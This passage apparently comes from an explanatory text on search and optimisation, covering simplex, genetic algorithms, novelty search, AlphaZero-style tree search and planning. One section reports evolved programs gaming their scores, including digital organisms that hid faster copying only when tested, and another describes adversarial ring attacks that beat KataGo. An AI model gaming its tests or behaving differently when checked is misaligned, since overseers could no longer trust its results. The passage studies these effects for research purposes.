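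Local search also cannot show that a formula has no solution. If WalkSAT finds nothing after a billion flips, the formula may have no solution, or the program's random choices may have missed one. A systematic search that rules out every possibility proves that no solution exists, and engineers need that kind of proof to show that a circuit can never fail.

### Climbing with no false peaks

For some problems, every local optimum is a best solution. The most important example is linear programming, in which the objective is a weighted sum of the variables and each constraint is a limit on such a sum. Suppose a factory makes x tonnes of one paint and y tonnes of another. It can make at most 3 tonnes of each and at most 4 tonnes in total, and its profit is 3x + 2y.

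The possible plans form a region with five corners. Their profits are 0 at (0,0), 9 at (3,0), 11 at (3,1), 9 at (1,3) and 6 at (0,3). In a region like this, some corner always has the highest profit. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher profit, until no neighbouring corner has one. From (0,0) it can reach the best plan, (3,1), in two steps through (3,0), or in three through (0,3) and (1,3).

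The method can't stop at a false peak. Suppose corner Q has a higher profit than corner P. The region has no dents, so the straight line from P to Q stays inside it, and the profit rises steadily along that line. Any direction leading from P into the region is a combination of the directions of the edges at P. If no edge at P led to a higher profit, no combination of them could either, so at least one edge must.

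In practice the simplex method usually climbs quickly, but for nearly every well-known rule for choosing the next edge, researchers have built examples in which it takes an extremely long route. A better rule might find a short route in each of those examples. Whether a short route always exists is a separate question about the shape of the region.

In the 1950s Warren Hirsch conjectured that n − d steps are always enough to get from any corner of the region to any other, where d is the number of variables and n is the number of flat sides (edges in two dimensions, faces in three). For the paint factory, the limit is 5 − 2 = 3 steps, and two are enough. Günter Ziegler's *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?* (2012) credits Victor Klee and David Walkup with the first counterexample, in 1967, a region that extends to infinity. Francisco Santos found a bounded counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded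 the conjectured limit by only about 5%.

Mathematicians therefore turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that the number of steps needed is at most some fixed polynomial in n and d. In 2010 Gil Kalai ran a public online collaboration to prove or disprove it. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a disproof on 24 November 2026. In some families of regions, the shortest route between two corners grows faster than any fixed power of n. If one of those corners is the start and the other is the only best plan, a simplex method that keeps to the edges must take at least that many steps, whatever rule it uses. The method is still guaranteed to reach the best plan, because there are no false peaks, but it may not do so in a reasonable time.

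A moderately larger neighbourhood would not help. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the result still holds if the method can jump between any two corners on the same face, as long as the dimension of these faces grows more slowly than any power of n.

A different neighbourhood does help. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial (2026)* shows that a short route always exists if steps can cut across the inside of the region. Each step follows a direction that an edge could have if the limits were different, and continues until it reaches the boundary. In the paint example, going from (0,3) to (3,0) along the edges takes two steps, but a step parallel to the edge between (1,3) and (3,1) gets there directly.

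Huiberts thinks the disproof has limited practical relevance. The smallest region it constructs seems to have about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real simplex programs do not follow the edges exactly. Among other techniques, they alter the limits slightly. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that versions of the simplex method that do this run in polynomial time, so the disproof means that such alterations provably speed up the method.

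Other algorithms don't climb. The ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 could solve linear programs in polynomial time, surrounds the possible solutions with a many-dimensional oval and tests its centre. If the centre breaks one of the limits, the method discards the half of the oval in which no solution can lie and draws a smaller oval round the rest. It works by elimination, somewhat as alpha-beta pruning does, and doesn't move from corner to corner. However, the number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of digits in the data. On the same day as the disproof, OpenAI published an algorithm for linear programming in which the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and limits alone.

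## Evolutionary search and misleading objectives, from 1975

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, whereas hill climbing and annealing improve one candidate at a time. It scores the candidates, selects the better ones as parents, makes varied copies of the parents, and repeats with the new population. Researchers in the United States and Germany tried such methods in the 1960s, and one German group at first rolled dice to choose its random changes. John Holland of the University of Michigan supplied a theory in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, runs much the same loop with language models writing the variations.

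### Two generations of bit strings

Holland's genetic algorithms represent each candidate as a string of bits. Suppose the strings have eight bits, the objective is to maximise the number of ones, and the population has four members. In each generation, the program keeps the two best strings as parents. It makes two children by crossover, cutting both parents at the same random place and swapping the parts after the cut. Each bit of a child then has a one-in-eight chance of flipping, which is called mutation.

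| Generation | Strings and scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11101000 (4), 00010110 (3), 01000100 (2), 00000001 (1) | 2.5 |
| First | 11101000 (4), 00010110 (3), 11110110 (6), 01011000 (3) | 4 |
| Second | 11110110 (6), 11101000 (4), 10110000 (3), 11101111 (7) | 5 |

The first two parents are 11101000 and 00010110. Cutting them in the middle and swapping the ends gives 11100110 and 00011000. Mutation then happens to change a 0 to a 1 in each, giving 11110110 and 01011000.

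In the second generation the parents are 11110110 and 11101000, and the cut comes after the fifth bit. Mutation removes a one from the first child, which then scores 3, and adds a one to the second, which scores 7. The best two strings are now 11110110 and 11101111. A cut in the middle would join the first half of the first string to the second half of the second and produce the perfect string, 11111111, without any mutation.

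### Building blocks

Holland thought that genetic algorithms work largely through this kind of joining. On his account, short patterns that raise the score spread through the population, and crossover combines them into longer ones. An eight-bit string contains 2⁸ = 256 patterns, because each position may or may not belong to a pattern. Scoring one string therefore provides a little evidence about all 256.

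Holland proved that when strings reproduce in proportion to their scores, a pattern whose strings score 20% above the average is expected to have 20% more copies in the next generation, minus those that crossover and mutation break. Short patterns survive best because fewer crossover cuts can fall inside them. An eight-bit string can be cut in seven places, and only three of these fall inside a block of four ones at the start, while all seven separate a one at the start from a one at the end.

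The main criticism is that this theorem covers a single generation and does not show that crossover assembles good blocks faster than a simpler method. In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland himself tested the idea on a problem that should have suited it well. The strings had 64 bits in eight blocks of eight, and a block added to the score only when all its bits were ones. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 trials on average, compared with about 6,200 for a hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell.

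When one string completed a block, its descendants soon took over the population. The zeros elsewhere in that string spread with the block and displaced good blocks that other strings had found. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that an idealised algorithm without this problem would easily beat the hill climber. Crossover can therefore help, but only if the population stays varied enough to have different blocks to combine.

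### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that no search method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible objectives. The theorem applies when the numbers of candidates and possible scores are finite, and when repeat evaluations of the same candidate are not counted.

A small case shows why. Three places in a row each have a height of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible objectives. One method looks at the left place and then the middle one. Another looks at the middle place first, then goes left if it found a 1 and right if it found a 0. The table lists the heights each method sees, in order.

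| Heights (left, middle, right) | Left, then middle | Middle, then left or right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two methods perform differently on particular objectives, but each of the four possible results appears twice in each column. Any measure of success based on the heights seen therefore has the same average for both methods.

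The general proof works by counting objectives. Suppose there are N candidates and s possible scores, and pick any list of m scores. The first candidate a method checks is fixed, and each later choice depends only on the scores so far, so the list determines which m candidates the method checks. An objective that produces this list must give those candidates those scores, but it can give the other N − m candidates any scores. There are therefore s^(N−m) such objectives, whatever the method. In the table, this number is 2^(3−2) = 2.

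As a result, a method that always goes downhill finds the highest point as quickly, on average, as one that climbs. Wolpert and Macready showed that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems people give it. They did not conclude that all methods are equally good in practice.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to solve all possible problems. Under a sharper version of the theorem, from 2001, the averages over a set of equally likely objectives must be equal if and only if the set contains every rearrangement of each objective's scores among the candidates. Suppose three places have heights 0, 1 and 2 in some order. All six orders together meet the condition, and looking at the left and middle places finds the 2 in four of them, as does looking at the left and right places. If the two orders with the 0 in the middle, which have two peaks, are removed, looking at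 the left and middle places finds the 2 in three of the remaining four orders, while looking at the left and right places finds it in only two.

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved that these results do not hold when a limit on the number of false peaks, or on how much the score can change between neighbours, excludes the most rugged objectives. Such limits are common. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, a 2-opt move replaces only two links, so it cannot turn the shortest tour of a thousand scattered cities into the longest.

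Igel and Toussaint also counted how many sets of objectives meet the condition. With eight candidates that each score 0 or 1, only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ possible sets do. This count is weaker evidence than the argument from limits on ruggedness, because real problems are not a random choice from those sets. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the few sets that meet the condition could have been the important ones. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) also calls the theorem a potentially poor guide in practice. But the theorem does rule out a method that is best without any assumptions about the problem. Hill climbing, for example, assumes that good candidates tend to have good neighbours.

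### When the objective points the wrong way

A problem can have a lot of structure and still mislead a search. Researchers call an objective deceptive when following it leads away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and releases them only after you push them together. The distance to the goal was deceptive in the same way for the grid robot that got stuck against the wall.

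Lehman and Stanley tested an unusual remedy on a simulated robot in a maze, where several dead ends came close to the goal. A small neural network steered the robot using six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that gave the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT searched for a network rather than a route. It began with very small networks and gradually added connections.

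In one version, networks scored more highly the closer their robots finished to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, a robot's score depended on how far it finished from places where other robots had finished:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. The distance to the goal did not affect which robots reproduced. The program used it only as a goal test, stopping when a robot finished within five units of the goal. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

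| Maze | Selected for novelty | Selected for closeness to the goal | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as selection for closeness to the goal, averaging 18,274 against 56,334. In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it. Selection for closeness discards robots that do this, but novelty search keeps them if they finish somewhere new. Once many robots have finished in the dead ends, others that finish there get a low novelty score.

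Novelty search does not have to try every network, because a great many networks send the robot to the same place. But this advantage depends on the walls. With two walls removed, robots could keep finishing in new places outside, and novelty search nearly always failed, though selection for closeness did no better.

Critics of novelty search have focused on what counts as new behaviour. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, used a grid of about 100 by 100 squares, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. When they added three irrelevant features to the description of behaviour, 29 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million trials.

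They then removed the irrelevant features and made the program treat certain pairs of squares as the same. When the paired squares were mirror images across the line from start to goal, and so equally far from the goal, the average number of trials fell from 63,440 to 27,427. Pairing squares near the goal with squares near the start reduced the number of distinct behaviours by just as much, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded, because the area around the goal now counted as familiar from the beginning.

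Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that finding a good description of behaviour may be as hard as solving the original problem. This seems a fair qualification of the maze result, because Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position, which is what the goal test measures, so they had not left the goal out entirely. When they described robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

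*When Novelty Is Not Enough* (Cuccu and Gomez, 2011) tried a task with a much larger range of possible solutions and found no advantage in selecting for novelty alone. A common remedy is to reward both novelty and progress on the task, as *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) does.

The success counts also don't show whether the robots were pursuing the goal. The goal stayed in one place, so a network could succeed by learning a route through that maze and ignoring the sensors that pointed towards the goal. Testing this would require moving the goal and seeing whether the robots followed it.

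### High scores for the wrong design

Distance to the goal was a poor guide in the hard maze, but a robot with a perfect score would still have done what Lehman and Stanley wanted. In other experiments, even the best-scoring candidate sometimes does not do what the experimenter intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprises from researchers who run evolution on computers, and many of them describe this problem.

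In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground for ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some of them turning somersaults to keep going. The score counted speed gained by falling, so starting tall raised it. Sims fixed this by giving the creatures time to collapse before measuring their speed.

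In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He almost immediately got programs with nearly perfect scores. These programs called for forces so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that the landing had put no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

Another experiment presented neural networks with a series of objects, some food and some poison. The networks had to learn from experience which objects were poisonous, because this changed every generation. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating every second object. From their scores alone, these networks seemed able to recognise poison. Putting the objects in random order removed the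 shortcut.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main environment eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

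When Ofria made the test inputs resemble those in the main environment, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some passed by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The organisms could appear to hide their abilities without any idea that they were being tested, because his test-based rule deleted fast copiers only if they showed their speed during the test.

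We can't infer from these stories how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and chose the best from 90 submissions. The group still thinks that a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is a similar loop, but without a programmer or a chosen objective. Organisms vary, and inherited traits that lead to more offspring become more common. Selection does not favour a trait because it will be useful later. Feathers, for example, probably first evolved in dinosaurs because they helped regulate temperature, and birds only later used them for flight.

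In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) accepts the standard view that evolution has no goal, since it does not follow a plan, but that its products behave in goal-directed ways, as when a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched. Okasha thinks the most promising explanation of the difference between real and apparent goals is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, which need not be conscious, and that this representation helps cause its behaviour. The system might compare the represented state with the actual one and act to reduce the difference. Natural selection would fail this test because no part of a population represents a future form and steers towards it.

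Okasha doubts that behaviour alone can settle what counts as a goal. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point on the side, but it is not pursuing anything. The working definition can exclude the marble because a ridge in its path would stop it, just as the card stopped James's iron filings. The definition is harder to apply to a salmon whose stream has dried up, since the salmon may have a goal that it can no longer reach.

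Observers can also infer the wrong mechanism from behaviour. *Portia* spiders take long detours when hunting, even if the detour takes their prey out of sight, and they seem to study the route before setting out. Experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they see. They can get round obstacles without planning a route, so they meet at least part of the working definition for much the same reason as Herbert, the can-collecting robot.

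Okasha is not sure that goal-directedness is a single natural category. Biologists have applied the term to migration, the control of body temperature and the growth of a tadpole into a frog, which work in very different ways. Perhaps all they have in common is that they remind people of someone pursuing an aim.

Biologists often write as if every organism had one overall goal, to reproduce. Okasha defends this as a useful shorthand when an organism's traits all evolved because they contributed to that end. The shorthand fails for an ant infected with a certain liver fluke, because most of the ant's behaviour helps it to reproduce but some helps the fluke instead. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where it is more likely to be eaten by a sheep, which the fluke must get inside to complete its life cycle.

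Even in a healthy organism, what a behaviour aims at can differ from the benefit that made it evolve. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant. Experimenters can use lamps to show that the plankton respond to light. But constant light does not itself seem to help them survive. Okasha suggests that the benefit is probably something that goes with it, such as avoiding predators. Selection favoured plankton that followed the light because doing so usually kept them safe in the water where they evolved.

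When the environment changes, what an animal pursues can differ from the outcome that selection favoured. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally the sea. On a beach with street lamps, many crawl inland and die. If we move the light, the turtles follow it, so by the working definition they are heading for the light, not the sea. AI researchers often use cases like this when discussing what goals training might give a neural network.

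## Search guided by learned judgement, from 1992

A tree search needs judgement to decide which branches to open first and to estimate how good a position is when it stops looking deeper. Chess programmers wrote most of this judgement by hand, and even Samuel's checkers program learned only how much weight to give the features on his list. Later programs learned both kinds of judgement from play, as a policy and a value function. The policy gives each possible move in a position a probability, which guides the choice of branches. The value function estimates how well the game will go from a position, so that the search can stop there.

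### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM introduced in 1992, learned a value function for backgammon. Looking ahead in backgammon takes a lot of computation. Two dice can fall in 21 ways, and there are typically about 20 ways to play each roll, so every turn multiplies the number of positions by about 400. TD-Gammon looked at most a few turns ahead and used a neural network to score the resulting positions.

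The network started with random weights and learned from games against itself. After each turn, the program adjusted the network to bring its estimated chance of winning from the previous position closer to its estimate for the new one. If the two estimates were 50% and 60%, the adjustment might raise the first to 51%. At the end of the game, the result replaced the second estimate. Samuel's program had made similar adjustments, but nothing in them tied the scores to winning.

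After 1.5 million training games, TD-Gammon lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices. The dice probably helped it learn, because they forced it into positions it would otherwise have avoided.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go has no dice, and it allows far more moves than chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go. Alpha-beta pruning was of little use without a way to score an unfinished game.

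In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone got round this by finishing the game at random. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

1. Selection: start at the current position and follow moves already in the tree, favouring those that have done well or that the search has seldom tried.
2. Expansion: on reaching a position outside the tree, add it.
3. Simulation: play the rest of the game from there with random or nearly random moves.
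4. Backup: go back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the result in its average.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. The result of one random game is a very poor guide to how good a position is, but the average of thousands is a better one. The tree also grows deeper along promising lines, so there is no fixed depth limit. Unlike beam search, which discards branches for good, this method can return to a neglected branch if the others start to do badly.

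DeepMind's AlphaGo added learned judgement to these steps. One network, which first learned to predict the moves of human experts, narrowed the search to likely moves. Another estimated who would win, and the program combined that estimate with the results of quick simulated games. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

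Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains that the program used a single network for both jobs. In the third step, it used only the network's estimate of the new position, with no simulated games. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

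### How a low prior starves a branch

In the selection step, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero choose the move a that has the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a) in position s, where

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

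U is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search visits the move and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

Suppose there are three moves, c is 1, and each move returns the same value on every visit. Move A is worth 0.3 and move B 0.2. Move C is a sacrifice worth 0.8, but the network gives it a prior of only 1%. An untried move starts with Q = 0. After 100 simulations, the state of the search is as follows:

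| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 78 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.39 | 22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The next simulation goes to A. C's true value does not affect this choice, because the search has not yet evaluated C. C gets its first visit only when its bonus, 0.01 × √N(s), exceeds the totals for A and B, which takes about 1,030 simulations. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for each move in training, so it would play A without ever evaluating C. If the priors for A, B and C were 55%, 35% and 10%, the search would try C after 21 simulations and soon prefer it.

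Although the rule never excludes a move in principle, a low enough prior works like forward pruning in practice and can make the search miss the best move.

### Training the network to copy the search

The search usually chooses better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaGo Zero's training turns this into a way of improving the network. The program plays a game against itself, searching before every move, and stores each position with the share of visits that each move received. It then adjusts the network by gradient descent to reduce

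(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …) + k‖θ‖².

In the first term, z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. In the second, each π is a move's share of the visits and each p is the probability the network gave that move. The third term discourages large weights. In it, θ stands for all the network's weights and k is a small constant.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search divides its visits among them in shares of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The second term is then about 1.39. Its minimum is about 0.80, reached when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. After many such adjustments, the network alone gives a high probability to the kind of move that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can find still better moves.

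The same loop can make the program overlook a move permanently. In the three-move example, C gets no visits, so its training target is zero and its prior falls further. To counter this, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the position where each training search starts, with a weight of 25%. If the noise for C is 0.4, its prior rises from 0.01 to 0.1075, enough for the search to try it early. But the noise applies only to the first move of the search, so it does not raise the prior of a neglected reply several moves deeper.

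AlphaGo Zero began training with random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict human moves. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did but played much worse. AlphaGo Zero was also surprisingly slow to learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early. One plausible reason is that the result of a ladder appears only after many moves, and a search with weak priors would rarely follow it that far.

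### Strength with and without search

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 in a tournament with five seconds a move. Without search, its network played the move it gave the highest probability and was rated 3,055. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four. If the Elo formula holds over the 2,130-point gap here, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

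After training, the network could choose a move in a single pass, without search, and still play almost as well as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 and searched using 176 graphics processors.

In chess, AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta program, examined 60 million. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also won a match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The position counts show how selective a search can be when its priors are good, but they overstate the reduction in computation, because AlphaZero ran a large network on specialised chips for each position and Stockfish used ordinary processors.

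An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks because it averages their evaluations, which tends to cancel errors, whereas alpha-beta search passes the most extreme errors up the tree. For example, if a network scores five positions 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3 when all are level, the average is correct, but taking the highest score gives an error of 0.3.

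That argument looks weaker now, because the strongest chess program in 2026, Stockfish, still uses alpha-beta. It now scores positions with a small, fast neural network instead of a handwritten formula. Stockfish scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, in the final of Season 28 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. AlphaZero had scored almost the same percentage against Stockfish in 2018. Stockfish also won Season 29, its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The Stockfish developers measured a further gain of up to 44 Elo points when they released version 19.

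Learned value functions have replaced handwritten ones in the strongest chess programs, but alpha-beta search remains in use. A fast network can apparently outperform a slower, more accurate one if the search examines enough positions.

### The ring attack in Go

KataGo learned from self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human. It was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers tested it, yet it can lose to an opponent that plays badly by ordinary standards. The researchers found such opponents by training a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's weights.

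*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo defends the ring too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo ran up to ten million simulations a move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

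More search does not reliably help, because the network that guides it scores positions with the ring of stones as safe until the capture is close. The search therefore tends to spend few visits on the moves that would save the stones. This resembles Berliner's horizon effect, but it comes from an error in the learned estimate rather than a fixed depth limit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the training games from positions containing such rings. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how both defences fared against newly trained attackers.

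| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |

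KataGo is already superhuman at 64 simulations a move. In the gift attack, it gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The attacker in the fourth row needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.

The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design caused the weakness. Ring attacks beat it too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. Two copies of a program misjudge the ring in the same way, so neither sets one up and neither loses a game by ignoring it. This remains a conjecture, but it fits the way a low prior can keep a move out of the training data.

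People see little difference between the variants and can easily learn to defend against all of them, whereas KataGo seems to have learned each pattern separately. The defences did make attacks harder at high levels of search. But KataGo, which can win against almost anything a human champion does, still loses to a few kinds of move.

### How much search is needed?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into programs. He wrote that this helps at first, but that general methods using more computing power eventually do better. His examples include Deep Blue in chess and the later success of self-play in Go. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power, but didn't say how to divide it between them.

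One extreme is to do no search during play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on chess positions that the Stockfish engine had evaluated. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that this network played at grandmaster level without search. The same paper describes another chess network, CF-240M, which found a long king march from a famous game by the grandmaster Nigel Short.

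This is strong evidence that a network can make good moves without comparing alternatives one by one. It is much weaker evidence that search is unnecessary, because the network learned to imitate evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. The word "amortized" in the title refers to doing the search while building the player, so that many later decisions can benefit from it.

A network trained to copy search can also lose correct moves that it finds partway through its computation. Leela Chess Zero's network learns to match the share of visits that its own search gives each move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026), the network alone solved 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles. The researchers also collected 8,648 puzzles that it got wrong even though one of its intermediate layers had ranked the right move first. The solution involved a sacrifice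 in 87% of these, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues then ran the search from Leela's training on the same puzzles. On average, 93% of its visits went to the correct move, so training would have corrected the network if such positions had come up, but they probably never did. The network had learned to favour safe moves, which works in most games. The full program can still find the sacrifices, but it needs more search to do so because of this preference. The puzzles are deliberately unusual, so they exaggerate how often this matters in a normal game.

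Searching longer does not always help either. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after a series of actions. The planner receives a picture of the goal, generates 300 blocks of five actions, and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, measured by the distance between the lists of numbers by which the model represents the pictures. It then generates new blocks similar to those and repeats the process, normally for 30 rounds.

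Such a planner can get stuck for the same reason as the grid robot. Liu and colleagues proved that it can stay still forever even if its predictions are perfect and each short search finds the best possible block. In their example, a point moves along the curve (s, s²) towards (2, 4), and each action can increase s by at most ⅛. At s = −1.5 the squared distance to the goal is 15.3. Five full actions take the point to s = −0.875, where the squared distance is 18.7. Every smaller move also increases the distance, so the best block is to do nothing. The planner would have to look 17 actions ahead to find a position closer to the goal than its starting point, so extra rounds of search over the same five actions cannot help.

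Their remedy is to give the planner a nearer target. The planner looks through recordings of earlier behaviour for a stretch that begins like the present situation and ends like the goal, then aims for what the recording shows five actions into that stretch. On four simulated tasks, two rounds of search towards this nearer target beat 30 rounds towards the final goal. The table gives average success rates, including for runs whose starting points the researchers had disturbed with five extra actions.

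| Method | Normal start | Disturbed start |
|---|---|---|
| Search towards the final goal, 5 actions at a time | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| The model's usual planner, 25 actions at a time | 26.6% | 26.9% |
| Search towards a nearer target, 5 actions at a time | 59.8% | 55.1% |
| Repeat the actions in the closest recording | 83.0% | 65.6% |
| Use the model to choose among recorded actions | 83.8% | 72.3% |

On a task of pushing an object into place, all 89 successes with the nearer target included a detour that temporarily increased the distance to the goal. Of the 125 failures with the final goal, 100 ended with the planner hardly moving.

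The experiment changed only the target in the first and third rows, so it isolates the effect well. But much of the success came from the recordings. From a normal start, repeating recorded actions succeeded more often than searching for new ones, and using the model to choose among the recorded actions added less than one percentage point. Prediction mattered more when the starting point had been disturbed and the recorded actions no longer quite fitted, raising success on the object-pushing task from 18.0% to 47.7%.

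## Training as search: would it produce networks that pursue goals?

AlphaZero searches because its programmers wrote a search procedure and connected it to a trained network. Most neural networks have no such procedure attached. But training is itself a search through possible networks, and some of those networks run searches of their own, so training might produce one. How likely this is and what such a network would search for depend on how training moves from one network to the next.

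### Gradient descent on two weights

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training is a local search in which each candidate is a complete set of weights. The objective, called the loss, measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Hill climbing would have to score neighbouring candidates one at a time, which would take far too long with billions of weights. Gradient descent uses calculus to work out how the loss depends on each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

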